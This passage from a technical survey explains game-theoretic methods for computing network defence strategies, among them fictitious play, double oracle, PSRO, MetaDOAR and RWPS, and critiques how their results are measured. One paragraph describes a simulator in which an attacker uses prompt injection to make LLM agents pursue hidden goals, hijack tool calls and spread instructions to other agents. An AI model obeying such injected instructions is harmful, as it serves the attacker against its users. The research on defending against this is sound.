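The average settles because it includes every past choice. If the defender has neglected a route, the attacker uses it until guarding it becomes the defender's best response, which moves the defender's average back toward guarding it. The thousandth choice changes an average by at most a thousandth, so the swings become smaller as the history grows. In iterated best response, the latest policy always has full weight, so the swings never shrink.

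Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, roughly the rate in the table. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten strategies per side, where the error shrinks only as one over the cube root of the number of rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the error can shrink even more slowly in other games, as one over an arbitrarily small positive power of the number of rounds.

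### Neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play needs a list of strategies and an exact best response in every round, and a large network game allows neither. Neural fictitious self-play, the method of Heinrich and Silver, replaces both with neural networks. Each player has two:

- The *best-response network* estimates the value of each action, as in ordinary Q-learning. It learns from a memory of recent play, which includes the opponent's behaviour.
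- The *average-strategy network* learns to imitate the player's own past best responses. Its memory holds a random sample of everything the best-response network has done since training began.

At the start of each run, a player chooses to follow its best-response network with a small probability η (0.1 in Heinrich and Silver's main experiment) and its average-strategy network otherwise. If both players always followed their average strategies, neither would produce new best-response moves for its average-strategy network to imitate, and if they always followed their best responses, each would train against a rapidly changing opponent. When training ends, the average-strategy network is the approximate equilibrium strategy.

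In a game with many steps, an average of past policies must account for how often each policy reaches a given situation. Suppose a defender has two past policies with equal weight. The first isolates a server in 90% of runs and then always restores it from a backup. The second isolates it in 10% of runs and then always waits. If the defender picks one of these policies at random and the server is isolated, the defender is nine times as likely to be following the first. The correct average therefore restores the server with probability 0.9, not the 0.5 that a plain average would give. The average-strategy network learns the correct probability because it trains on situations in proportion to how often the past policies reached them.

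Heinrich and Silver tested the design on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. Exploitability fell to 0.06, about what exact fictitious play achieves after 1,000 rounds. When they replaced the random sample of past moves with a window of recent ones, training diverged. They also trained ordinary deep Q-learning agents against each other, which produced highly exploitable strategies. The averages of those strategies were also highly exploitable, so recording an average is not enough. Heinrich and Silver attribute the design's advantage over deep Q-learning to its slowly changing opponent, which gives the networks steadier data.

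The convergence proof for fictitious play extends to approximate best responses if their errors shrink to zero, but nothing guarantees that a neural network's errors will. Xue and colleagues write that basing their method on neural fictitious self-play ensures convergence, but this holds only for the idealised version.

Xue and colleagues also describe how weak best responses can do lasting harm on a road network. Early in training, the attacker often takes routes that cannot reach any target. The defender then learns from a poor opponent, and the attacker's bad moves enter its own average strategy. To prevent this, they make the attacker choose among complete valid paths, or pairs of start and target, instead of one road at a time.

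### Nash Q-learning

Nash Q-learning uses equilibrium calculations inside the value function. Ordinary Q-learning gives a value to each of the player's own actions. Nash Q-learning gives a value to each *pair* of actions, one by the defender (d) and one by the attacker (a):

Q\*(s, d, a) = r(s, d, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, d, a) V\*(s′)

The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation given earlier, except that V\*(s′), the value of equilibrium play from the next state, replaces the value of the player's best action. In each state, the values Q\*(s, d, a) form a payoff matrix. The algorithm alternates between solving these matrices for their equilibria and using the solutions to update the values.

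Suppose the three-route game repeats every day. The game ends if the sensor catches the attacker. Otherwise, the attacker collects the asset and plays again the next day, when all three assets are back in place. The discount factor is 0.8.

If the algorithm starts by valuing the future at zero, the first matrix is the original game, with value 3.75. The second update adds 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 to every successful attack, so the routes are now worth 13, 9 and 6. In the equilibrium of this new matrix, the defender guards them with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.06. With further updates, the probabilities settle at 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14, and the value at about 8.15. The third route is now worth guarding because catching an attacker anywhere prevents later attacks.

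A realistic network has too many states to store a matrix for each. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, train one neural network, the critic, to produce the whole matrix from both sides' observations. A solver finds the equilibrium of that matrix. Separate policy networks for attacker and defender then learn to reproduce the equilibrium probabilities, each using only what its own player can observe.

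Unlike classic Nash Q-learning, the critic is trained to estimate future value as if both players will continue with their current policies rather than play the equilibrium. Xie and colleagues chose this because equilibrium values fluctuated too much early in training. The two calculations agree if the policies eventually match the equilibria in every state, but Xie and colleagues do not prove that this will happen.

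Hidden information also means that matching the equilibrium of each matrix does not guarantee an equilibrium of the game the players face. Suppose the defender can't tell whether the attacker controls server A or server B. The critic can distinguish the two cases because it also receives the attacker's observations, so its equilibrium might be to restore A in one case and B in the other. A defender trained to imitate both will restore each about half the time, but the best defence under uncertainty might be to investigate first or isolate both servers.

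Xie and colleagues evaluated their trained defender only against a scripted attacker, which doesn't measure its distance from equilibrium.

### Double oracle

Double oracle works with complete strategies. It begins with a small pool for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each side may use only the strategies in its pool.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching *all* strategies.
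3. Add any best response that improves on the current result to the pool. If neither side can improve, stop.

The three-route game takes three rounds if each pool starts with route 1 alone.

| Round | Sensor positions in the pool | Attack routes in the pool | Equilibrium of the restricted game | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Guard 1, attack 1; loss 0 | Attack route 2, gaining 6 |
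| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | Guard 1, attack 2; loss 6 | Guard route 2, losing 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Guard with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, attack with 0.375 and 0.625; loss 3.75 | None |

In the third round, the algorithm checks the third route. The attacker would gain 3 by attacking it, less than the current 3.75, and the defender would raise its own loss to 7.5 by guarding it. Double oracle therefore stops at the exact solution of the full game without adding the third route to either pool. On a large network, the solver can avoid listing a huge number of useless strategies in the same way.

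Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium when best responses are exact and each side has finitely many strategies. The algorithm adds a new strategy in every round until it stops, so it must eventually stop. When it does, neither side can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game.

The double oracle algorithm is proven to converge, but it can take many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium uses all three moves, so the algorithm has to add every one. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game. In partially observable stochastic games, the usual model of enterprise network defence, this can happen no matter how the algorithm chooses between equally good strategies.

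### Policy-space response oracles

In an enterprise game, each strategy is a complete policy, and there are too many policies to search them all. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a framework introduced by Lanctot and colleagues, keeps the structure of the double oracle algorithm but replaces its exact calculations with learning and simulation.

1. Start with one policy for each side, such as choosing actions at random.
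2. Run the simulator for every pair of attacker and defender policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Calculate from the table a mixture over each side's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each side by reinforcement learning. For each training run, draw the opponent from its current mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

The mixture in step 3 does not have to be an equilibrium. Several of the earlier methods are special cases of PSRO that differ in the opponent used for training.

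| Opponent during training | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The policy currently being learned | Independent learning |
| The most recent finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All past policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium mixture of the restricted game | Double oracle |

Training against the exact equilibrium mixture is sometimes slower than the alternatives. Lanctot and colleagues argue that the new policy can overfit to the few opponents in that mixture and learn nothing about situations those opponents never create. They therefore give every policy in the pool at least a small probability of being the opponent.

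Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, instead stop the equilibrium calculation early, once neither player can gain much by switching strategies in the restricted game. In two-player Leduc poker, this reduced exploitability faster than exact equilibrium mixtures, fictitious play or the method of Lanctot and colleagues. The resulting approximate mixtures tended to be less exploitable in the full game than the exact equilibria of the restricted game. An exact solution to an incomplete game can rely heavily on the absence of certain strategies from the opponent's pool.

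Two security papers from 2019 use this approach. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* combines double oracle with Q-learning for a defender that keeps changing a system's configuration. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* uses a similar loop to decide which security alerts to investigate. The loop stops when neither side's newly trained policy earns more than its current mixture of policies, and the paper describes the result as an approximate equilibrium.

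### What approximate best responses lose

When best responses come from reinforcement learning, the stopping test shows only that training did not find a better strategy, whereas with exact best responses it proves that none exists.

When training stops, the newly trained policy does no better than the current mixture. If every trained policy earns within ε of the true best response, the true best response can therefore beat that mixture by at most ε. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) use this reasoning to call the result an ε-Nash equilibrium. But researchers normally can't measure ε for a training run, because doing so would require the exact best response, which they couldn't compute.

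A failed search can mislead both players. Suppose that in the first round of the three-route game, the attacker's training finds route 3, which gains 3, but misses route 2, which gains 6. The new policy is still an improvement, so the algorithm adds it. The defender responds by learning to guard route 3. The restricted game now has only routes 1 and 3. At its equilibrium, the defender guards route 1 with probability 10/13 and route 3 with probability 3/13, for an expected loss of 2.31.

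If the attacker's next training run also misses route 2, neither side finds an improvement and the algorithm stops with a measured exploitability of zero. The true exploitability is 3.69, because the defender never guards route 2 and a competent attacker gains 6. The trained defence is therefore no safer in the worst case than a fixed sensor on route 1, which also loses 6.

On real problems, training can easily miss a good response. In CyGym, an action may involve any subset of the machines on the network. Ten machines have 1,024 subsets, before counting the different things a player could do to each machine. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) found that this made it hard to apply reinforcement learning directly, and developed a specialised search for good responses.

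PSRO also estimates its payoff table from a limited number of simulations, so the mixture may be wrong even for the policies in the pool. Researchers may run out of time before the stopping test succeeds.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained attacker

A common way to test a trained defender is to freeze its policy, train a new attacker against it and measure how much the attacker gains. The best possible attacker would gain at least as much, so, apart from sampling noise, this gain is a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss.

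Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how large the shortfall can be. They trained an exploiter, which combines reinforcement learning with search, against simple poker strategies whose exact exploitability is known. They compared the exploiter with local best response, which uses a hand-written poker rule. The figures are in big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per game.

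| Strategy under test | Exact exploitability | Found by the trained exploiter | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained exploiter achieved nearly all of the possible gain against two strategies but only 69% against the third. Local best response did well against that one but missed about a third of the possible gain against random play. Each result is a valid lower bound on the possible gain, so the highest is the most informative. A researcher who tests a network defender with several learning algorithms, long training runs and hand-written attacks should likewise report the defender's worst result rather than its average.

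The uneven shortfall can change how defenders rank. If the exploiter had found all of a strategy's exact exploitability of 2.0, that strategy would have looked worse than always calling, which scored 1.61, even though it is less exploitable. A similar error could affect a comparison between an equilibrium defender and a fixed heuristic, because a trained attacker can probably learn to exploit a regular weekly scan more easily than a complex randomised policy. The equilibrium defender may then look better partly because it is harder to learn to beat within the training budget.

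Timbers and colleagues saw an extreme case in chess. Their exploiter learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish could still beat the agent. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it won no games early on and so had no successes to learn from. An attacker that never reaches a target in its first training runs could fail for the same reason, and the defender would then appear secure.

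Some studies measure exploitability only against existing policies. Lanier and colleagues, for example, calculate it for CyGym and a related simulator within a fixed pool of six or seven policies per side. This suits their purpose of comparing ways to estimate the payoff table. But a score of zero means only that no policy in the pool does better, and a newly trained attacker might still find a weakness.

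## Computing equilibria on large simulated networks

PSRO works on any game that a computer can simulate, but two of its steps take a lot of computation on large networks. Training a best response is hard because one action can combine many devices with many exploits or repairs. Filling in the payoff table is slow because the simulator has to run every attacker policy against every defender policy many times.

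A defender that can apply any of 20 operations to any group of machines has about 20,000 possible actions at each step on a network of 10 machines and about 21 million on a network of 20.

The payoff table grows more slowly. When two players' pools each grow from nine policies to ten, the table gains 10² − 9² = 19 entries. But each entry needs many simulations because chance affects the outcome. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that PSRO spends more time on these simulations than on training. In its example of a four-player game with ten policies per player, updating the table takes about 3.4 million simulations, while training one best response takes about 10,000.

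The imbalance is much smaller with two players. At the same 1,000 simulations per entry, the 19 new entries take 19,000 simulations, about as many as training one best response for each side. As the pools grow further, filling the table takes more simulations than training. In the enterprise network experiments of Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), building the table took most of the computing time.

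### Searching one device at a time

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) developed DOAR (Double Oracle with Actor Response Ascent) to find best responses in CyGym. Each player has two neural networks. The *actor* proposes actions, and the *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s.

In a standard method of this kind, the actor outputs a list of numbers, and the program picks the largest number in each block of the list. One block might determine the type of action and another the exploit. Because the program settles each block separately, the choices often fit together badly. DOAR instead uses the critic to search for an action, in a procedure called beam search:

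1. For each device, list every action that affects only that device, plus doing nothing.
2. Estimate the value of each listed action with the critic and keep the best few (five in the experiments).
3. Draw one of these at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The experiments used τ = 0.5, and a smaller τ would favour the top candidate more strongly.
4. Merge the draws into one joint action on all the devices for which the draw was not "do nothing".

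With 20 operations, the critic scores 21 candidates per device, or 210 on a network of 10 devices and 420 on a network of 20. The number of candidates grows linearly with the number of devices, while the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

However, the search can miss actions that are valuable only in combination. Suppose an attacker can reach an important server through either of two machines. Blocking one machine lowers the defender's score by 0.5 points and achieves nothing, because the attacker uses the other. Blocking both lowers the score by 1 point but prevents a loss of 5. The critic assigns a value of −0.5 to each block on its own and 0 to doing nothing. If blocking and doing nothing are the only two candidates for each machine, DOAR blocks a given machine with probability 0.27 and both machines only 7% of the time.

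The merging step can also change the actions the search chose. A joint action has only one type, and the published algorithm takes the highest-numbered type among the draws. If the search picks "clean" for one machine and "upgrade" for another, both machines get the same operation.

Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that DOAR can miss combinations, but note that double oracle can make progress with any better response, even if it isn't the best. If the search fails to find a better response, one may still exist.

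### Considering only a few devices

DOAR still scores candidates for every device at every step, which is slow on a network with thousands of them. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) therefore add a small controller that first selects the devices DOAR may act on. They call the combined method MetaDOAR.

The controller describes each device i by a fixed random identifier, its number of connections, and whether it is visible or belongs to the attacker. One small neural network converts this description into a list of numbers zᵢ, and another converts the player's observation o into a list h(o) of the same length. The device's score is:

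score(i | o) = zᵢ · h(o) + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and b is a learned constant. The information on attacker ownership comes from the simulator's true state, which CyGym normally hides from the defender. If the defender's controller also receives this information, the defender has an advantage it wouldn't have on a real network.

MetaDOAR keeps the k visible devices with the highest scores. For a network of M devices,

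k = max{1, α⌈log₁₀(max(10, M))⌉}

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The main experiments used α = 1, which gives one device on a network of 10, three on a network of 1,000 and four on a network of 10,000. The selection can change at every step, so a policy may still act on many machines over time.

MetaDOAR trains the controller by averaging the scores of the selected devices and adjusting the networks so that this average predicts the immediate reward. Devices selected before a high reward tend to score higher afterwards. This assigns credit crudely, since all the selected devices share it, and it may undervalue precautions that help only later. Lanier and Vorobeychik call the rule heuristic and do not claim that it converges.

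MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them when a later state's list h(o) matches a stored one to three decimal places. When a device changes, it discards the stored values for that device and its immediate neighbours. It regularly deletes old entries and recomputes about 1% of the values it would otherwise reuse. These measures limit the error from outdated estimates, but nobody has proved a bound on it.

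There is a bound for the error from ignoring devices. In each state, compare the value of the best possible action with that of the best action on the selected devices. Let Δ be the largest such difference in any state. Against a fixed opponent strategy, the total loss in value is at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

because the player loses at most Δ at each step and discounts later losses by γ. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100 times the largest loss at a single step. If ignoring devices never costs more than 0.1 at any decision, the total loss is at most 10.

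The proof assumes that the player knows the optimal action values, can work out the relevant state from its observations, and always picks the best action the controller allows. It doesn't account for errors from stored estimates. Nobody has measured Δ for a trained controller, because that would require the optimal values, which take too much computation to find. A single state in which the controller leaves out a crucial server could make Δ large. The bound therefore describes how errors accumulate but doesn't show that any particular trained policy is close to a best response.

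### What the MetaDOAR results measure

Lanier and Vorobeychik compared MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other learning methods on simulated enterprise networks. The table gives what they call average player utility per device. Higher values are supposed to be better.

| Devices | DOAR | Best of the five other methods | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 50.01 ± 25.00 | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
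| 50 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 2.27 ± 0.63 | 2.97 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 0.96 ± 0.21 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

MetaDOAR has the highest average score at every network size, and its average on 1,000 devices is twice DOAR's. But each error bar comes from only two training runs with different random seeds. If the error bars are standard errors, DOAR's two runs on 10 devices scored about 0 and 50, so the comparison at that size is little evidence of which method is better.

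The measure itself is a bigger problem. To describe how DOAR's outer loop converges on 1,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik average the attacker's and defender's utilities and divide by the number of devices. The table appears to use the same measure. They formally define the contest as a zero-sum game, in which this average would always be zero. The positive values imply that the simulated game is general-sum, like the original CyGym.

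A method can have a higher average of attacker and defender payoffs even when its defender does worse. Suppose one method produces an attacker that gains 100 and a defender that loses 20, for an average of 40, while another produces an attacker that gains 200 and a defender that loses 60, for an average of 70. In the 2025 CyGym experiments, the equilibrium attacker gained 1,328 and the defender lost 14.7, so an average of the two would almost entirely reflect the attacker's gain.

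The average does not measure exploitability. Researchers could compare the defenders by training new attackers against each one, or by matching each method's defender with every other method's attacker.

The experiments provide better evidence about computing time and memory. MetaDOAR was usually about as fast as DOAR or faster, and it could handle 20,000 devices, where the general multi-agent learning methods ran out of memory. On 1,000 devices, total utility was 138.7, 138.9 and 135.1 when the controller could select 3, 15 and 150 devices, respectively. The number selected made little difference to average total utility, but these figures don't show whether the defender was equally secure in each case.

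### Simulating fewer pairs of policies

Some methods reduce computation by replacing the payoff table with results from games already played during best-response training. Liu and colleagues call these methods *simulation-free PSRO*. The program records how each opponent in the pool performs against the policy in training and gives more weight to the more successful opponents. However, older results become outdated as that policy changes, and a larger pool leaves fewer games per opponent. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the pool's size and remove a weak policy when a new one would exceed the limit.

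Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), which Lanier and colleagues introduced in September 2026, keeps the payoff table but simulates only some of its entries and predicts the rest.

1. Train three small neural networks to predict the payoffs for a pair of policies. Each network learns from a different random sample of all the pairs simulated so far. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement σ measures its uncertainty.
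2. Solve the game 32 times, each time using a random 80% of the policies and drawing the unknown payoffs at random around their predictions. Average the solutions to estimate how often an equilibrium uses each defender policy (pᵢ) and each attacker policy (qⱼ). Blend these probabilities with a uniform distribution, so that none is zero.
3. Give each unsimulated pair the score pᵢ × qⱼ × σᵢⱼ.
4. Simulate the pair with the highest score, or with probability 0.15 a pair chosen at random. Repeat, retraining the networks from time to time, until the simulation budget runs out.
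5. Fill in the remaining entries with predictions and solve the game.

The score is higher for pairs of policies that have an uncertain payoff and that the equilibrium plays with high probability. If an equilibrium plays two policies with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and the uncertainty about their payoff is 0.1, the score is 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.05 each, the score is only 0.00225, even if the uncertainty is 0.9.

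The random choices protect against errors that the networks cannot detect. RWPS can describe a policy by its actions in a sample of situations, but two policies that act alike in that sample may behave differently in other situations. Lanier and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule using only such descriptions and past results can miss a crucial attacker policy unless its budget covers the full table.

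### Which payoff errors matter

If no entry in an estimated payoff table is wrong by more than τ, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game has exploitability of at most 2τ in the true game. This standard bound is of little use for RWPS, which by design allows large errors in entries that should not affect the solution.

Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound, their Lemma 1. Let Δᵢⱼ be the defender's estimated payoff minus its true payoff when defender policy i meets attacker policy j. If p and q are the players' equilibrium probabilities in the estimated game, the most the defender could gain by switching strategies is at most

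max over i of [Σⱼ qⱼ(−Δᵢⱼ)] + Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Δᵢⱼ

The first term covers alternative policies that the estimates undervalue, and the second covers any overestimate of the defender's current strategy. Both terms weight each error by qⱼ, so errors involving attacker policies that the equilibrium never uses do not affect the defender's bound. The attacker's bound has the same form, with errors weighted by the defender's probabilities.

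For example, take three policies per side in a zero-sum game, with these estimated losses for the defender:

| | Attacker policy 1 | Attacker policy 2 | Attacker policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender policy 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defender policy 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Defender policy 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The numbers are the same as in the three-route game, so the equilibrium is too. The defender uses its first two policies with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, the attacker uses its first two with probabilities 0.375 and 0.625, and the expected loss is 3.75.

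Suppose the true loss in the bottom-right cell is 4, not 0. Neither player uses its third policy, and a player who switches to it still faces only the opponent's first two. The strategies therefore remain an exact equilibrium despite the error. Lemma 1 gives a bound of 0, while the standard bound is 8.

Suppose that cell is correct but the true loss in the top-right cell is 8, not 3. The attacker's third policy would then gain 0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 3 = 6.125, an improvement of 2.375. Lemma 1 gives a bound of 0.625 × 5 = 3.125, compared with 10 from the standard bound. If the true loss in that cell were lower than 3, the third policy would be even less attractive to the attacker, and the error would do no harm.

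The entries that matter are those in which at least one of the two policies belongs to the equilibrium. If the pools contain n_D defender and n_A attacker policies, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of such entries is

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

This is eight of the nine entries in the example, so it saves little. With 21 policies per side and an equilibrium that uses two on each side, it is only 80 of 441 entries. If the equilibrium uses 12 on each side, it is 360 entries, and simulating the whole table takes only slightly more computation.

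In 240 test runs on three artificial games, the new bound was four to six times tighter than the standard one. But calculating it requires the true payoffs, which a researcher working with a real simulator wouldn't have.

Lanier and colleagues also give a bound that needs only simulated payoffs. It assumes that every alternative the researcher hasn't simulated earns the highest possible payoff. The bound held in all 48 tests but was much too pessimistic. In two of the games it averaged about 0.94 of the payoff range, although the average exploitability was below 0.04. With 80 relevant entries, lowering the bound to 0.05 would take 32,640 simulations, about 18 times as many as simulating the whole table four times. RWPS can therefore find a good solution with few simulations, but proving that it is good may take more simulations than the original table.

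### How much the predictions and the score contribute

Lanier and colleagues tested the two parts of RWPS separately in artificial games with 21 strategies per side. In one game, each strategy has a hidden quality, and the payoffs depend on the qualities of both players' strategies. In the other, Colonel Blotto, each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields. The table gives the average exploitability after 12 rounds of PSRO, as a fraction of the payoff range. Exploitability here accounts for every strategy in each game, including those not yet in the pools.

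| How the payoff table was filled | Hidden quality | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs simulated, average value for the rest | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Random pairs simulated, learned predictions for the rest | 0.058 | 0.162 |
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| All pairs simulated | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In both games, the learned predictions account for 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and choosing pairs by score accounts for the other 38%. RWPS used 256 simulations, and the full table used 784. The full table was still significantly better on Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium uses many strategies. The difference in the hidden-quality game was not statistically significant.

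### Results on simulated networks

The same researchers then tested RWPS on CyGym and on a new simulator, the Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG), whose nodes are AI agents built on large language models. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent then pursues the attacker's goal, possibly while still completing its normal task, and can pass malicious instructions to other agents that receive its output.

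The attacker chooses which agent to target, how valuable a goal to pursue, and how to deliver the instructions. Redirecting one of the agent's calls to a software tool does more damage than adding a goal alongside its normal task, but is easier to detect.

The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut its connections. Audits are unreliable but more likely to detect valuable goals. A reset erases the agent's working context. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to find out which ones it still controls. The game is general-sum because the two players value outcomes differently.

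The CyGym test used six policies per side, with 25 of the 36 payoffs already known. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more pair, while random sampling without learned predictions needed most of the remaining 11. Choosing pairs at random but predicting the remaining payoffs worked nearly as well as full RWPS, so the score used to choose pairs added little.

The score mattered more on ANSG, where 36 of 49 payoffs were known in advance. Full RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after one new simulation, compared with four when it chose pairs at random. For this result, Lanier and colleagues replaced the neural networks with a simpler model that estimates how well each policy generally performs, because with so little data the networks' predictions were worse than using the average payoff.

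RWPS had no advantage on a third network simulator, Cyberwheel. The differences between payoffs were smaller than the random variation between simulations, and every method that simulated additional pairs came within about 0.015 of zero exploitability.

The exploitability figures for all three network simulators cover only the six or seven policies in each player's pool, so even perfect simulation of every pair would not reveal a stronger attack outside the pool. Finding such an attack depends on the best-response search. If DOAR misses a combination of devices or MetaDOAR never selects the right machine, the attack will not enter the payoff table.

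## Tests of fixed strategies against attackers that learn or change

Several studies keep the defence fixed and change the attacker, either by training a new one or scripting a harsher one. These tests show how much a fixed strategy loses against an opponent its designers did not plan for. They don't show whether an equilibrium strategy would lose less, because none of the studies below includes one.

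### Blocking a fixed set of attack techniques

*The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed defences on a graph whose nodes are attack techniques instead of machines. The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. A link from one technique to another means that a real attacker followed the first with the second. The graph has 1,110 techniques and 6,653 links and draws on 1,031 reports about 220 hacking groups and campaigns. A simulated ransomware attack starts from one of 12 entry techniques, such as phishing, and succeeds if it reaches the step of encrypting the victim's data.

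The defender completely blocks a fixed set of techniques. In earlier work, three of the same researchers chose the sets with integer programming, an exact method for optimising yes-or-no choices. They found that cutting every route requires blocking at least 25 techniques. For budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20, they looked for sets that disconnect as many entry points from the target as possible and lengthen the remaining routes.

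Two kinds of attacker each ran 1,000 simulated campaigns against each set. The baseline attacker doesn't learn. It chooses its next technique at random, favouring the transitions that appear most often in the reports. The other uses Q-learning. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the target, and loses 50 for trying a blocked technique and 0.1 for any other step. Both can backtrack and can retry a blocked transition up to ten times.

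The learning attacker succeeded more often at every budget below 25, and its successful attacks took only 15 to 25 attempts on average, even against the larger sets. At a budget of 25, neither attacker could succeed because the graph had no route left to discover, so a fixed defence is optimal at that budget.

The success count covers all 1,000 training campaigns, including the early ones, when the attacker was untrained. The attacker began by choosing every move at random, and the share of random moves fell by 0.1% after each campaign. That share was still 37% at the end and averaged about 63%. A fully trained attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

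On the other hand, some of the learner's lead may come from trying unusual routes rather than from learning. Random exploration normally gives every available move the same chance, while the baseline prefers popular techniques, which the defences often block. Comparing the learner with an attacker that chose uniformly at random and never learned would show how much of the lead comes from this difference. Learning clearly contributes something, because the success rate generally rose during training whenever the defender blocked anything.

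For a defender whose budget grows over time, following the best plan for each smaller budget does not lead gradually to full protection. Only three of the 20 techniques in the second-largest set are among the 25 that cut every route, so a defender already blocking those 20 would have to drop 17 blocks and add 22 new ones. The full cut also stops only the transitions in the reports, so an attacker who combined two techniques in a new way could get around it.

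With fewer than 25 blocks, some route stays open, and an attacker with hundreds of attempts against an unchanging defence has a good chance of finding it. Changing the blocked techniques between campaigns would make any learned route less reliable. Shin and colleagues leave testing this for future work, along with a Stackelberg version of the problem.

### Planning against a known attacker

The most widely used tests of learned network defence are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on the CybORG simulator. Entrants submit a defender, and the organisers score it against scripted attackers. The score consists of penalties, so the best results are close to zero.

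The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three zones. The attacker starts on an employee's computer and tries to disrupt a critical server in the innermost zone. The defender can examine a machine, set up decoy services on it, remove malicious software or restore it to a clean state. Restoring a machine interrupts its normal work. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for the server. The other, Meander, takes over every machine in a zone before moving to the next.

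The scripts never change, so a defender can prepare for exactly these two opponents. The winning entry, CardiffUni, used a separate policy trained against each script and a rule to identify which script was attacking.

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, took this approach further by planning during the attack. They used the challenge's source code to build a model of the network, including the attacker's behaviour. At each step, the defender does the following:

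1. It maintains a large sample of possible network states that fit what it has observed so far.
2. It draws a state from the sample and simulates what would happen after various actions, building a tree of possible futures.
3. It spends more simulations on promising branches. For each action it adds a bonus to the average simulated score, c√(ln N / n), where N counts the visits to the current situation, n counts the times it has tried that action there, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Rarely tried actions get a larger bonus.
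4. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best average, observes the result and starts again.

The program also skips actions that are pointless according to the model, such as starting a decoy that is already running or restoring a machine that it estimates to be clean. This shrinks the search tree by 90–95%. Hammar and colleagues prove that the chosen actions converge to the best possible ones as the search time and the number of sampled states grow. The table compares CardiffUni with tree search over 100 steps, with tree search given 30 seconds per decision. The margins are standard deviations across three random seeds.

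| Attacker | CardiffUni | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −13.69 ± 0.53 | −13.32 ± 0.18 |
| Meander | −17.16 ± 4.41 | −16.05 ± 0.96 |
| Either script, with equal probability | −15.28 ± 4.18 | −14.68 ± 1.02 |
| B-line, with the layout of two zones randomised | −429 ± 167 | −13.32 ± 0.18 |

In the first three rows the two methods perform about equally well, though tree search needed no training and CardiffUni needed 2,000 minutes. Once trained, CardiffUni decides much faster, in about a ten-thousandth of a second. The last row shows how closely CardiffUni's policy fits the original network. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) also uses a model of the challenge and reports that its trained policy outperforms CardiffUni.

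These results are the best argument for preparing against a fixed model of the attacker. If most intrusions come from tools that repeat the same steps, a defender does better by planning for those steps than by guarding against an ideal opponent, as it did in the three-route game when the attacker was predictable enough. But the proof of optimality applies only to the attacker in the model. Tree search handled a new layout well, but the benchmark results include no attacker that departs from the scripts.

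### Training a new attacker against the same defenders

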